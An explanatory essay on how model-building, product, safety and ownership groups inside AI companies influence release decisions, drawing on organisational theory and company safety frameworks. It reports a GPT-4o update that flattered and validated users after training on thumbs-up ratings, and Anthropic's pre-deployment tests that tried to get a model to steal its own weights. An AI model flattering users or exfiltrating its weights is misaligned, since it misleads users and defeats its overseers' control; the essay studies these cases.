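# Internal groups in AI companies: what they want and how they influence what is released

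## The groups inside an AI company and the kinds of power they hold

After training a large AI model, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide whether, when and with what safeguards people outside the company may use it. News reports usually attribute this release decision to the company as a whole, but within the company, those who build models, those who sell them, those who look for their dangers and those who own the business often disagree about what to release and when.

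Model-building teams are the research, training and infrastructure staff who make the model. Product teams turn the model into a service, set its launch plans and are responsible for usage and revenue. Safety teams test models for dangers, design safeguards or study how to make models behave as intended. Controlling owners are the founders, shareholders, trusts or parent companies that can choose the board or decide shareholder votes. Staff shareholders are employees who hold shares or similar rights in their company, or are due to receive them.

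The groups overlap because some of these labels describe a person's job and others describe what the person owns. A researcher who trains models and is due to receive shares is both a model builder and a staff shareholder. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early-2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, describes the line between worker and owner in AI labs as "more of a gradient". The chief executive is harder to place because he or she runs the company day to day, hears from all five groups, and in several AI companies is also a founder.

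### From training to release

Model-building teams begin with pretraining, in which a model learns general language ability from an enormous body of text. They then shape it into a usable assistant, a stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model, describes this stage in unusually plain terms. Staff first train the model on good answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, staff score the answers by a set of reward signals, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

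The choice of reward signals and their weights shapes how the finished model behaves. These signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In the update that OpenAI withdrew, staff had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. User satisfaction, which product teams are responsible for, can therefore shape a model long before a launch meeting.

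Safety teams can start testing a model before its training ends. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model taken during training. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the final judgement rests on both the version meant for release and the trend across earlier snapshots. (A system card is the report on testing that a company publishes with a model.) Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and outside groups, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran others.

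AI companies choose how much to test each model. For a model that does not advance the frontier, Anthropic may skip expensive tests such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October, Anthropic (2026) used only automated tests to judge the risk from chemical and biological weapons. That may well be sensible for a weak model, but someone has to classify the model as weak before the fuller tests have been run.

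Next, the company usually uses the system internally. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed this way first, and some never to be released, because a model that speeds up a company's own research may be worth more to it used internally than sold. Model-building teams benefit most directly from this use, and outsiders see little of it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that visible problems in a public model often push a company to improve it, whereas internal use has no such outside check.

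Anthropic's record of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a check at this step. Staff could previously use a new snapshot as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a 24-hour hold before the model could be used in its own coding tools and similar systems. Specialists in alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its makers intend), interpretability (what goes on inside it) and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. For instance, they replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers and tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the files that make up a trained model. They combined their findings into a single recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before the company allowed wider use. Internal use began on February 24, 2026.

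The hold uncovered fewer problems than its designers had hoped. Anthropic later reported that it found the most concerning behaviour only by monitoring internal use, and that the 24-hour window had led testers to focus on the most blatant failures. It still judged the exercise worth repeating.

Before a public release, the safety findings go to whoever must judge the risk. Companies differ a good deal in who must sign off. At Anthropic it is the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose title comes from the company's safety framework, a set of published rules that link a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The decision can also be to limit the release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, access for selected users and access through the developer's own servers among the options. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners,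 for defensive cybersecurity, after finding that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. The company chose this restriction even though its safety framework did not require it.

Product teams are most involved around the launch, when they set plans, prepare the service and watch how people use it. At OpenAI the last test before launch is often an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and staff compare their ratings and habits with those of everyone else. In April 2025 the A/B test and automated evaluations of a GPT-4o update looked good, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, citing the positive signals from users, and finished the rollout on April 25. By April 28 it was withdrawing the update because the model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled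 their anger.

The evidence doesn't quite support reading this as product people overruling safety people, since OpenAI named no team on either side and described the testers as experienced model designers. The episode does show that OpenAI gave a favourable measurement more weight than an unquantified doubt. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and did not test for flattery. OpenAI afterwards committed to letting behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good.

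### Shares, boards and company form

Owners can affect a release without taking part in any of these steps. Equity is part ownership of a company, usually held as shares. It gains value when the company does, and it often carries votes. Technology companies pay many employees partly in equity, or in rights that turn into equity later, and they rarely hand it over all at once. Employees earn the shares by staying, on a schedule called vesting, which commonly lasts four years with nothing earned in the first twelve months. Someone who leaves early normally gives up any unvested shares.

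Shares in a private company do not trade on a stock exchange, so an employee may own valuable shares but have little cash. A tender offer lets employees sell their shares to the company, or to investors it has approved, at a stated price during a limited period. The timing matters to staff because a scandal or a delayed product just before the sale could cost them money.

The board of directors has ultimate legal responsibility for running the company, and it can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders normally elect the directors, though some AI companies give part of that right to a trust or a foundation. In an ordinary company, directors work mainly for the shareholders' financial benefit. Anthropic and the company through which OpenAI does business are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside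 the shareholders' interests. This duty leaves directors a lot of discretion because it doesn't specify how much profit to give up for safety. It also doesn't give a safety team the right to stop a launch.

### Four kinds of power

The most visible kind of power is formal authority, the recognised right to make or overrule a release decision. A chief executive or a committee may hold this authority. Companies have approval procedures largely to specify who has it.

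People without the authority to approve a launch may still control what the decision depends on, such as test results, computing time, working safeguards and estimates of what a delay would cost. Those who supply these have informal influence, which is the ability to shape a decision without the right to make it.

A controlling owner can stay out of release decisions and instead choose who makes them. The owner's right to elect directors, who can replace the chief executive, is also formal authority, but over people rather than decisions. It can influence releases even when no one uses it, because an executive who knows what the owners want may do it without being asked.

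Employees can also leave or withhold their work, which gives them more power the harder they are to replace. AI researchers have been very hard to replace. The venture capitalist writing for Brookings reported an AI technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and pay of $5 million a year or more for the best-known researchers. The figure of 100 is second-hand, and he conceded that it had grown. He invests in the industry and wanted to persuade staff to use their power, so he is likely to be optimistic about it. Even he doubted that any single employee could stop a release, and he noted that a company's leaders control the budgets that training depends on.

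### An invented dispute

Suppose a company has just finished training a model. The product team wants to launch in three weeks, because two large customers expect the model by then and a rival has announced its own. The safety team asks for six weeks, four for outside testers and two to fix what they find, because early tests suggest that the model is much better than its predecessor at breaking into computer systems.

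The chief executive has the formal authority to set the date, but she has to rely on what others give her. The safety team writes the report on cyber risk, and a line such as "we cannot rule out serious misuse" would make an early launch hard to defend afterwards. Only the product team talks to the two customers, so nobody else can easily check whether they would really go elsewhere. Infrastructure staff, on the model-building side, allocate the computers. If they give the testers half the machines they asked for, testing may take nine weeks instead of six, which would make the testers' reasonable request for time look excessive.

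The founder, who holds most of the votes, does not come to the meeting. But the chief executive knows that he can replace the directors, who can replace her, and that he has been talking about the rival all month. She has a smaller version of the same power, since she could move the sign-off on cyber risk from the head of safety to someone more eager to launch.

Two engineers then say they will resign if the model ships in three weeks. They built the filter meant to block requests for help with hacking, and without them it won't be ready in six weeks, let alone three. But the chief executive has some reason to doubt they would leave, because both have shares vesting next month and the company plans a tender offer soon after.

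### Three ideas from the study of organisations

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others, who bargain over its goals and settle for results that are good enough for each. They rejected the idea of a company as a single mind maximising profit, writing that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." Spare resources, which they called organisational slack, help to keep the coalition together. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm—40 Years and Counting*, a later review, counts the book among the most influential management books ever written. Applied to the dispute, the theory suggests that the groups will bargain over the launch date rather than calculate the best one. The likely result is that the two customers get the model in three weeks, with its hacking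 abilities restricted, and everyone else waits for the tests. Spare computers make such a bargain easier, because the testers can have more machines without taking them from another group. The theory is less helpful for predicting which group will give up more.

In the principal-agent problem, one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ and who often knows more about the work. The chief executive is an agent of the board and a principal to her own teams. On this view she should distrust both teams' dates. A product team judged on revenue has reason to exaggerate the cost of waiting, and a safety team that will take the blame for a disaster has reason to ask for six weeks when five would do. She can get independent information by hiring outside testers or calling the customers herself, or she can change what the teams gain from an early launch. Giving staff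 shares is a standard remedy because it aligns their financial interests with the owners', but here it could make things worse. If the launch raises the share price and the harm from misuse falls on people outside the company, shares bring the safety team's interests closer to the owners' but not to the public's. A further problem arises when an agent has several principals, which is roughly the position of the chief executive of a public benefit corporation. Investors want the launch and the company's stated purpose may favour the delay, so she can cite whichever supports the date she already prefers.

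Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is about what people do when they think an organisation they belong to is getting worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave and readier to argue, and a believable threat to leave gives their arguments more force. The two engineers are using voice backed by a threat of exit. Hirschman's account suggests that they will argue first and resign only once they think arguing has failed, and unvested shares would delay them further by making it more expensive to leave. He also warned that if exit is too easy, the members who care most about the decline may leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics. If the engineers resign and the company launches in three weeks anyway, the next safety team to ask for six weeks will have two fewer people to support it. The commentary for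 Brookings is more hopeful, predicting that others, often with similar ideas, will replace those who resign. That depends on whom the company hires, and the people who resigned will no longer be there to help choose.

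## What each group wants, and why the groups overlap

In the invented dispute, the product team wanted to launch in three weeks and the safety team wanted six. Their managers may reward them for different things, or people who worry about AI may tend to take safety jobs and would have asked for six weeks in any job. Knowing which explanation is right would help predict what a company will release. A cautious researcher who moves to a product job will become less cautious if rewards drive her conduct, but will keep arguing for the same delays if her beliefs do.

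### What companies reward

Product teams have the clearest goals. Product managers decide what a product needs and get it ready for customers. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, most of them at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product jobs in several countries. Interviewees said that promotion depends on "shipping", or releasing a product. One manager, whom the paper calls Jae, wanted a promotion but couldn't get it without a launch.

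In the survey, about 77% of respondents said that a lack of clarity about what "responsible" use of AI means was a problem for them or their team, while only 37% named a lack of incentives. This suggests that better incentives alone would not be enough for many product managers, because they still would not know what to do differently.

Smith and colleagues also found that respondents whose company had a policy on generative AI had 14.44 times the odds of doing adversarial testing, in which staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. The paper's abstract describes practices as "up to fourteen times more likely", which overstates the result because odds are not probabilities. If 5 in 100 people without a policy did such testing, the figure would imply about 43 in 100 with one, rather than the 70 that the abstract's wording suggests. The same respondents reported both the policy and their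 own behaviour, so the survey can't show that the policy caused the testing.

Other staff often regard product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether a product launches. The managers told Smith and colleagues that they were more like guardrails, upholding rules that senior leaders set. That may be true, but it also suits them to believe it. One manager at a company with many layers of approval trusted that colleagues had already checked the tool. The survey respondents worked in manufacturing, retail and finance as well as technology. Many product managers in the study built on models that other companies had trained, whereas a product lead at OpenAI or Anthropic can ask the people who made the model.

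Safety work is harder to reward because prevented harms are hard to count. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. All worked on "responsible AI", a broad label that covers fairness, privacy and accountability as well as safety. Eleven of them did this work as volunteers, alongside their official jobs. Interviewees most often said that their employers measured them on work that brought in revenue, and that performance reviews took no account of responsible AI. Some defended their work in commercial terms, saying that fixing a problem before launch costs less than fixing it afterwards.

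A few years later, more companies had specialist teams, but they had not adapted how they measured success. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom had experience of responsible AI work, and about 40 hours of observing talks and workshops. The interviewees said companies were organised around launches and a few headline metrics, such as revenue or monthly users. An intern whose team wanted to slow down a harmful feature had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving it alone. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. Engineers asked ethics staff for a pass mark on fairness, such as 80% or 85%, but often there wasn't one.

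The same interviewees thought objecting to a launch was personally risky. One had started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to be the person who told teams to cancel a launch, and he had no protection if he did. Reorganisations made the work harder, since ethics staff relied on personal relationships to get anything done. The intern had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused, some citing confidentiality agreements, so the study may have missed the people under the tightest restrictions.

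These findings don't transfer directly to today's frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models. Few of their safety staff are volunteers, and they can show concrete results, such as a dangerous ability they found, a filter that blocks misuse, or a finished report. But rewarding discoveries has its own problem, because when a tester finds nothing, a manager can't easily tell whether the model is safe or the tester did a poor job.

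*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025 and found that responsible AI work had become more professional and routine, but that support from employers was still uneven. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, which gives them direct knowledge of the industry but also a possible conflict of interest. Most of the studies relied on interviews, with 27 people on average, and only two ran controlled experiments. Only nine included participants from Asia, so the review provides very little evidence about companies like DeepSeek.

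Researchers of this kind have studied model-building teams less. These teams' results are scores on tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning, or the same performance from a cheaper training run. The teams also care about being ahead. In a September 2024 account from the *Wall Street Journal*, Mint reported that stronger competition had frustrated OpenAI researchers who had valued working there because it seemed to be the leader. A researcher can want that status without caring about sales, and may even resent a launch if serving millions of users takes computers she wanted for the next model.

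Controlling owners gain when the company becomes more valuable, and some also have to keep it from failing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that many frontier developers are start-ups with enormous losses, so their owners and managers probably feel pressure to survive as well as to dominate the market. The paper infers this from the companies' finances rather than from interviews. The argument applies less well to Google DeepMind, whose parent company makes large profits from other businesses. Owners can also want something other than money, and several founders of AI companies say they do.

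Staff who own shares are rewarded through the company's value rather than a performance review, and they share that reward with all other shareholders. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may hold back information from outside reviewers if a launch, or a rise in the company's value, acts as a collective reward. A tester with shares then has two reasons to be careful about what she says, since bad news may annoy her manager and make her colleagues poorer. The warning is plausible, but it is a prediction, not an observation of what staff have done.

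### What staff say they believe

Surveys only partly support the idea that people in AI believe whatever their job rewards, with model builders relaxed about the technology and safety staff alarmed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. The groups differed much less over whether to care about such risks, and 77% of all participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. The survey doesn't show whether safety work makes people worried or worried people choose safety work.

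*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Companies use strong models internally partly to automate this research, so some of these researchers were probably contributing to the risk they named.

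In 25 interviews, academics were more sceptical than company researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers see models before release, so they may know something academics don't. They may also have joined because they already expected rapid progress, or have come to expect it from working with colleagues who do. So few interviews aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

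By 2026 staff at several AI companies were voicing the same worry. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) drew on interviews with a dozen employees to describe how researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google responded. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories had signed a letter in July. On July 28 a GitHub user copied what was probably an earlier version of that letter's list of signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Of the 1,134 people on it, 267, or nearly a quarter, had withheld their names, so their employers could not see that they had signed.

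*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Employees who knew what a release would involve feared that executives would choose profits over safety. People who talk to reporters are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, so this is poor evidence of how common the fear is, though better evidence that it exists among people with access to the models.

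The executives don't openly disagree with the worried staff. The Irish Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees he was willing to slow down alongside rivals, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", citing a recent model whose pretraining it had delayed to improve security. An executive and a safety researcher can both believe that AI is dangerous and still disagree about a launch, because the executive also has to think about investors, rivals and payroll.

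Staff may also keep quiet about what they believe. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy. As reasons, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted by the industry and 40% fear of losing equity or vesting. "AI worker" could mean a researcher at a frontier laboratory or someone who adds a chatbot to a shop's website, so the survey is weak evidence about the laboratories. A company could remove the fear of losing equity by protecting its critics' shares, but they might still fear being blacklisted by other employers.

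### Research against product at OpenAI

In 2024 OpenAI staff described a conflict that seems to set researchers against product people. Mint reported this, based on interviews with current and former employees and others close to the company, just after Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, announced that she was leaving. More than 20 researchers and executives had quit that year. The company had grown from 770 to 1,700 employees since the previous November and had appointed its first chief product officer. Some longtime employees said building products distracted from pure research. Tim Shi, a former employee, thought the research and product cultures attracted different kinds of people.

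The research side's complaints differed. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team, wrote when he left OpenAI that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Other critics complained that the company had lost its lead over rival developers. Someone who wants more time for safety and someone who wants to regain the lead may both dislike the product division, but they would use its computers for opposite purposes.

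The dispute over GPT-4o shows how hard it is to predict people's priorities from their departments. Executives wanted to announce the model before a Google event and gave staff nine days for safety testing. According to people familiar with the project, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI replied that a flaw in the method had inflated the result and that the model was safe to release under its criteria. Murati was a senior executive, not a member of a safety team, but she repeatedly delayed other products, including search and voice, because she thought they weren't ready.

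Those who defended OpenAI's commercial turn also had a reasonable case. The company's annualised revenue had reached about $4 billion, but it was still losing billions a year and needed the revenue to fund research on its largest models. Some staff also saw releasing AI as part of the company's purpose, because they believed it could improve people's lives only if people outside the laboratory could use it.

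Only some of the people who left OpenAI chose research over products. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the former chief scientist, started a company that intends to develop advanced AI without releasing products along the way. Leike and another co-founder, John Schulman, went to Anthropic, which sells a chatbot and access to its models, so their objections to OpenAI, whatever they were, were not to commerce itself.

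### People who belong to several groups

The five groups overlap, so it is difficult to predict a person's interests from a single group. Chris Olah, for example, is a safety researcher at Anthropic, known for his work on interpretability, and one of its seven co-founders. Financial Express reports that the company's revised prospectus lists his holding as about 243 million shares, a figure that may include options and shares not yet delivered. He also has one of the seven votes in Founder LLC, the founders' company, which controls 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

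Suppose Olah argues for delaying a model because his team can't explain something they found inside it. He would be speaking as a member of a safety team, but also as an owner who might lose more from the delay than almost anyone else involved in the decision. His colleagues could take his warning more seriously for that reason. They could also wonder whether he requires too much evidence before he gives a warning. His job and shareholding aren't enough to tell which reaction is right.

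Jared Kaplan's jobs overlap even more. He was first author of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which found that a language model's errors fall predictably as developers increase its size, training data and computing power. That result gave companies a reason to spend heavily on bigger models. Kaplan became Anthropic's chief science officer, and in October 2024 he also became its Responsible Scaling Officer, who signs off on safety, replacing Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. Someone who builds models may be well placed to judge what they can do, but Kaplan is also judging work he has spent much of his career on.

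The seven founders have nearly equal shareholdings, although they do very different work. The largest, Dario Amodei's, is less than 2% bigger than the smallest, Daniela Amodei's. If Olah and Tom Brown, the first author of the paper that introduced GPT-3, disagreed about a launch, the size of their holdings could hardly explain it, so one would have to look at their jobs or beliefs. This is only a small test of what causes disagreements, because founders who have worked together for years are not typical employees and their private disagreements rarely become public.

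Infobae, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to do the same kind of work at OpenAI, as head of its Preparedness team. The team assessed catastrophic risks until OpenAI reportedly dissolved it in July 2026, and he stayed to work on what follows if AI systems can improve themselves. Leike had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic two years earlier. Safety staff therefore have professional ties across companies, and their reputation among peers may matter to them as much as their next review. Someone in Scandinaro's position who had kept shares in Anthropic would also own part of a rival of his employer.

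These are senior people, and most employees have fewer roles. But even an ordinary model builder belongs to two groups if she receives shares, and her daily work often doesn't fit clearly into one group.

### Training from human ratings

The method that turned language models into chat products began partly as safety research. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train systems to pursue goals that people can recognise but can't write as a formula. A system that pursues a badly written formula may do something nobody wanted, and the risk grows as systems become more capable.

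The method works in a loop. A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. Researchers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each clip a score. The probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B depends on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point difference gives about 73%. The system then practises getting high scores, people compare its new behaviour, and the reward model improves. Without anyone defining a backflip mathematically, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do one from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

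OpenAI later applied the method to language. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's answers (*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, 2022). Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Researchers had started this work because they worried about badly specified goals, but it also made models more useful. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

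It's hard to credit this method to one group. Safety researchers developed much of it, model builders made it work at scale, and product teams gained a chatbot that people wanted to use. Techniques that train a model to do what people want can also teach it to flatter them. The thumbs-up signal in the flattering GPT-4o update came from the same family of techniques, with customers in place of hired raters.

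Some people who worry about AI regard the early research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a mistake, because it made models more profitable and so sped up the race to build them. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that researchers needed a basic method before they could work on harder safety problems, and that avoiding it would mostly have delayed progress until a more sudden jump later. The disagreement depends on how soon companies would have found another way to make language models useful. Product teams had strong reason to look for one, which favours Christiano's view, though even a year's delay might have been valuable.

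### Contradictory class locations

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright worked on a similar problem in the 1970s. Marxist theory divided capitalist societies mainly into owners, who control production, and workers, who sell their labour. A factory manager didn't fit neatly into either group, because he gives orders to workers but can lose his job as they can. In *Class, Crisis and the State* (1978), Wright proposed that such people occupy "contradictory class locations". They share some interests with owners and others with workers, and these interests can conflict.

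Wright asked who controls investment, the physical means of production and other people's labour. Owners of large companies control all three, and ordinary workers control none. A manager may control other people's labour and some equipment but have no say over investment. He also described "semi-autonomous employees", who don't manage anyone but have a lot of control over their own work, and placed them between workers and the self-employed. He gave researchers as an example.

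A senior AI researcher fits this description well even if she owns no shares. She chooses many of her own problems, may direct a small team and may decide how to use thousands of chips, but she doesn't decide whether to raise another $10 billion. A small shareholding makes her richer when the company does well, but it doesn't change her position much, because Wright's early theory is about control, not income, and her shares don't let her choose the board. Founder LLC, by contrast, has control without income, since its share in Anthropic carries no claim on profits.

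Wright's later book, *Classes* (1985), gives more weight to what people gain from the assets they own or control, including scarce skills. This version describes staff shareholders better. A researcher with rare skills can demand high pay and take part of it as shares, which turns her skills into ownership. If her shares become valuable enough that she no longer needs the job, she has become closer to an owner, although her work may not have changed.

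The theory is much less useful for explaining disputes about releases. Wright was interested in who benefits from whose labour, whereas a safety team arguing for a delay is often worried about people outside the company. Two researchers with the same pay, shares and freedom at work are in the same class location, but one may sign a letter calling for a pause while the other thinks it is foolish. The theory explains why employees who own shares feel divided loyalties, but it can't predict which side a particular employee will take.

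### People who rate the answers

This account of overlap starts from well-paid employees and leaves out many of the people who do the work. AI companies rely on contracted data workers to write sample answers, compare responses and label harmful text. These workers usually work for an intermediary, receive no shares in the AI company and take no part in launch meetings. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that Sama, a contractor, had paid workers in Kenya between about $1.32 and $2 an hour to label text for OpenAI, including descriptions of violence and sexual abuse.

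In Wright's terms, this position is not contradictory, because the workers control neither investment nor equipment nor anyone else's labour. They have little control over their own labour either, because the AI company or its contractor writes the instructions for rating an answer. Their judgements shape how a model behaves, but a rater who thought the instructions were dangerous would have little power to change them. The research literature also tends to place them outside the company. Deng and colleagues group data annotators with end users and subject experts as "external stakeholders", whom staff often find difficult to involve.

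One reply is that data workers are too varied to form a class. Some are now doctors, lawyers and programmers who earn far more per hour than the workers in Kenya and do the job alongside another career. Their interests in pay and security differ, and they work for different contractors in different countries, which makes it hard for them to act together. Still, in May 2023 more than 150 workers in Nairobi who had moderated or labelled content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form a union.

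A better reply is that there probably is a class division in the making of AI, but it is between employees who can own part of the company and contractors who can't, not between model builders, product teams and safety teams. A safety researcher and a product manager who argue about a launch may both become rich if the company succeeds, while the contractor who rated the model's answers gets the same hourly pay whichever of them wins the argument.

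### Role, shares or belief

The interview studies suggest that an employee's role best predicts how they will act when a launch looks risky. Product managers described promotions that depend on launches, and ethics staff learned to describe harms as product flaws so that product teams would listen. But these are people's own accounts, mostly from companies that don't train frontier models. Someone who attributes their actions to their targets may be right, or may prefer that explanation to other ones.

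Belief seems to matter most when acting on it is expensive. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, describes how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and declined to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He risked about $2 million in vested equity, or 85% of his family's net worth at the time. His shareholding alone would have led him to sign. But Kokotajlo is well known partly because his choice was unusual. People who shared his worries but signed and said nothing don't appear in the record, and there may have been many more of them.

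Shareholding has the weakest direct evidence so far. The prediction that shared gains keep people quiet is sensible, and 40% of Movchan's respondents said something like it, but nobody seems to have compared what employees with large and small holdings actually did. The evidence only tentatively suggests that role shapes everyday conduct, such as which tests someone runs and which dates she defends, while belief explains some of the rare acts that require personal sacrifice. Shares may influence conduct mainly by discouraging people from speaking at all.

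Better evidence would come from cases where one of role, money or belief changes while the other two stay roughly the same. When a safety researcher joins a product team, her shares and beliefs don't change on the first day, so an early change in what she objects to would suggest that her new role is the reason. Vesting dates could help isolate the effect of money, because the company sets them long in advance. If employees raised more concerns in the month after a large vesting date than in the month before, without changing jobs, money would be the likely reason. To measure belief, someone would have to ask staff for their views when they join, before the job has had time to change them, and then record how they act in launch reviews.

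The companies already have much of this information in review comments, job histories and share records, but they have little reason to publish it, so an outside survey is a more realistic source. In 2026 AIWI worked with Coventry University on an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people might raise, what stops them and how their employers handle those they do raise. Respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for, and AIWI has promised a report. The survey could show how often staff at these companies keep quiet and why they think they do. It would also need to include questions about what shares they own to distinguish the influence of owning shares from that of belief.

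## Who may approve or stop a release

An employee's job, shares and beliefs affect what she argues for, but her company's procedures determine who has to listen to her. The leading AI companies set out part of these procedures in their safety frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists accountability and conditions for halting development among the features that these frameworks share. Some companies name the person who decides, while others refer only to "governance bodies".

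A framework also applies only to the dangers it covers. OpenAI's covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and it counts harm as "severe" only if thousands of people would die or be gravely injured, or if the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The GPT-4o update that flattered users in 2025 was far below that threshold, so OpenAI could have launched it without violating the framework.

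### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the most detailed account of who does what. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, but in December the latest published version still seemed to be version 2, from April 2025.

Staff run automated tests on each model the framework covers and collect the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews the report and judges whether the model has crossed one of two thresholds. A model with High capability makes known ways of causing severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability creates a new way to cause severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. If the results are unclear, the group can ask for deeper work, such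 as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts.

Once a model crosses a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which describes how the model could cause severe harm, what protects against each possibility and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend further safeguards. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The group has the final say only on whether the framework applies to a model when this is unclear.

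OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board, not management. OpenAI (2025) says the committee oversees major releases. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Other commitments give the committee more power. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee and the full board could delay a release over safety concerns. The terms on which Delaware's attorney general accepted the company's restructuring in October 2025 let the committee halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. There seems to be no public case of it doing so.

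OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union. It sets a much lower bar for serious harm than the Preparedness Framework does, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. For release decisions, though, it relies on the procedure in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI calls "the foundation" of its approach.

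### Five companies compared

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies. The table below follows the paper for every company except OpenAI. The paper covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced with version 3 in February 2026, so some details in Anthropic's row may be out of date.

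| Company | Gathers the evidence | Advises | Decides | Can overrule | Is only informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff who test models and write the two reports | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | Employees who ask for a summary; the public, for major releases |
| Anthropic | Staff who write reports on capabilities and safeguards | Colleagues and outside experts, but no standing committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named for a single release | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
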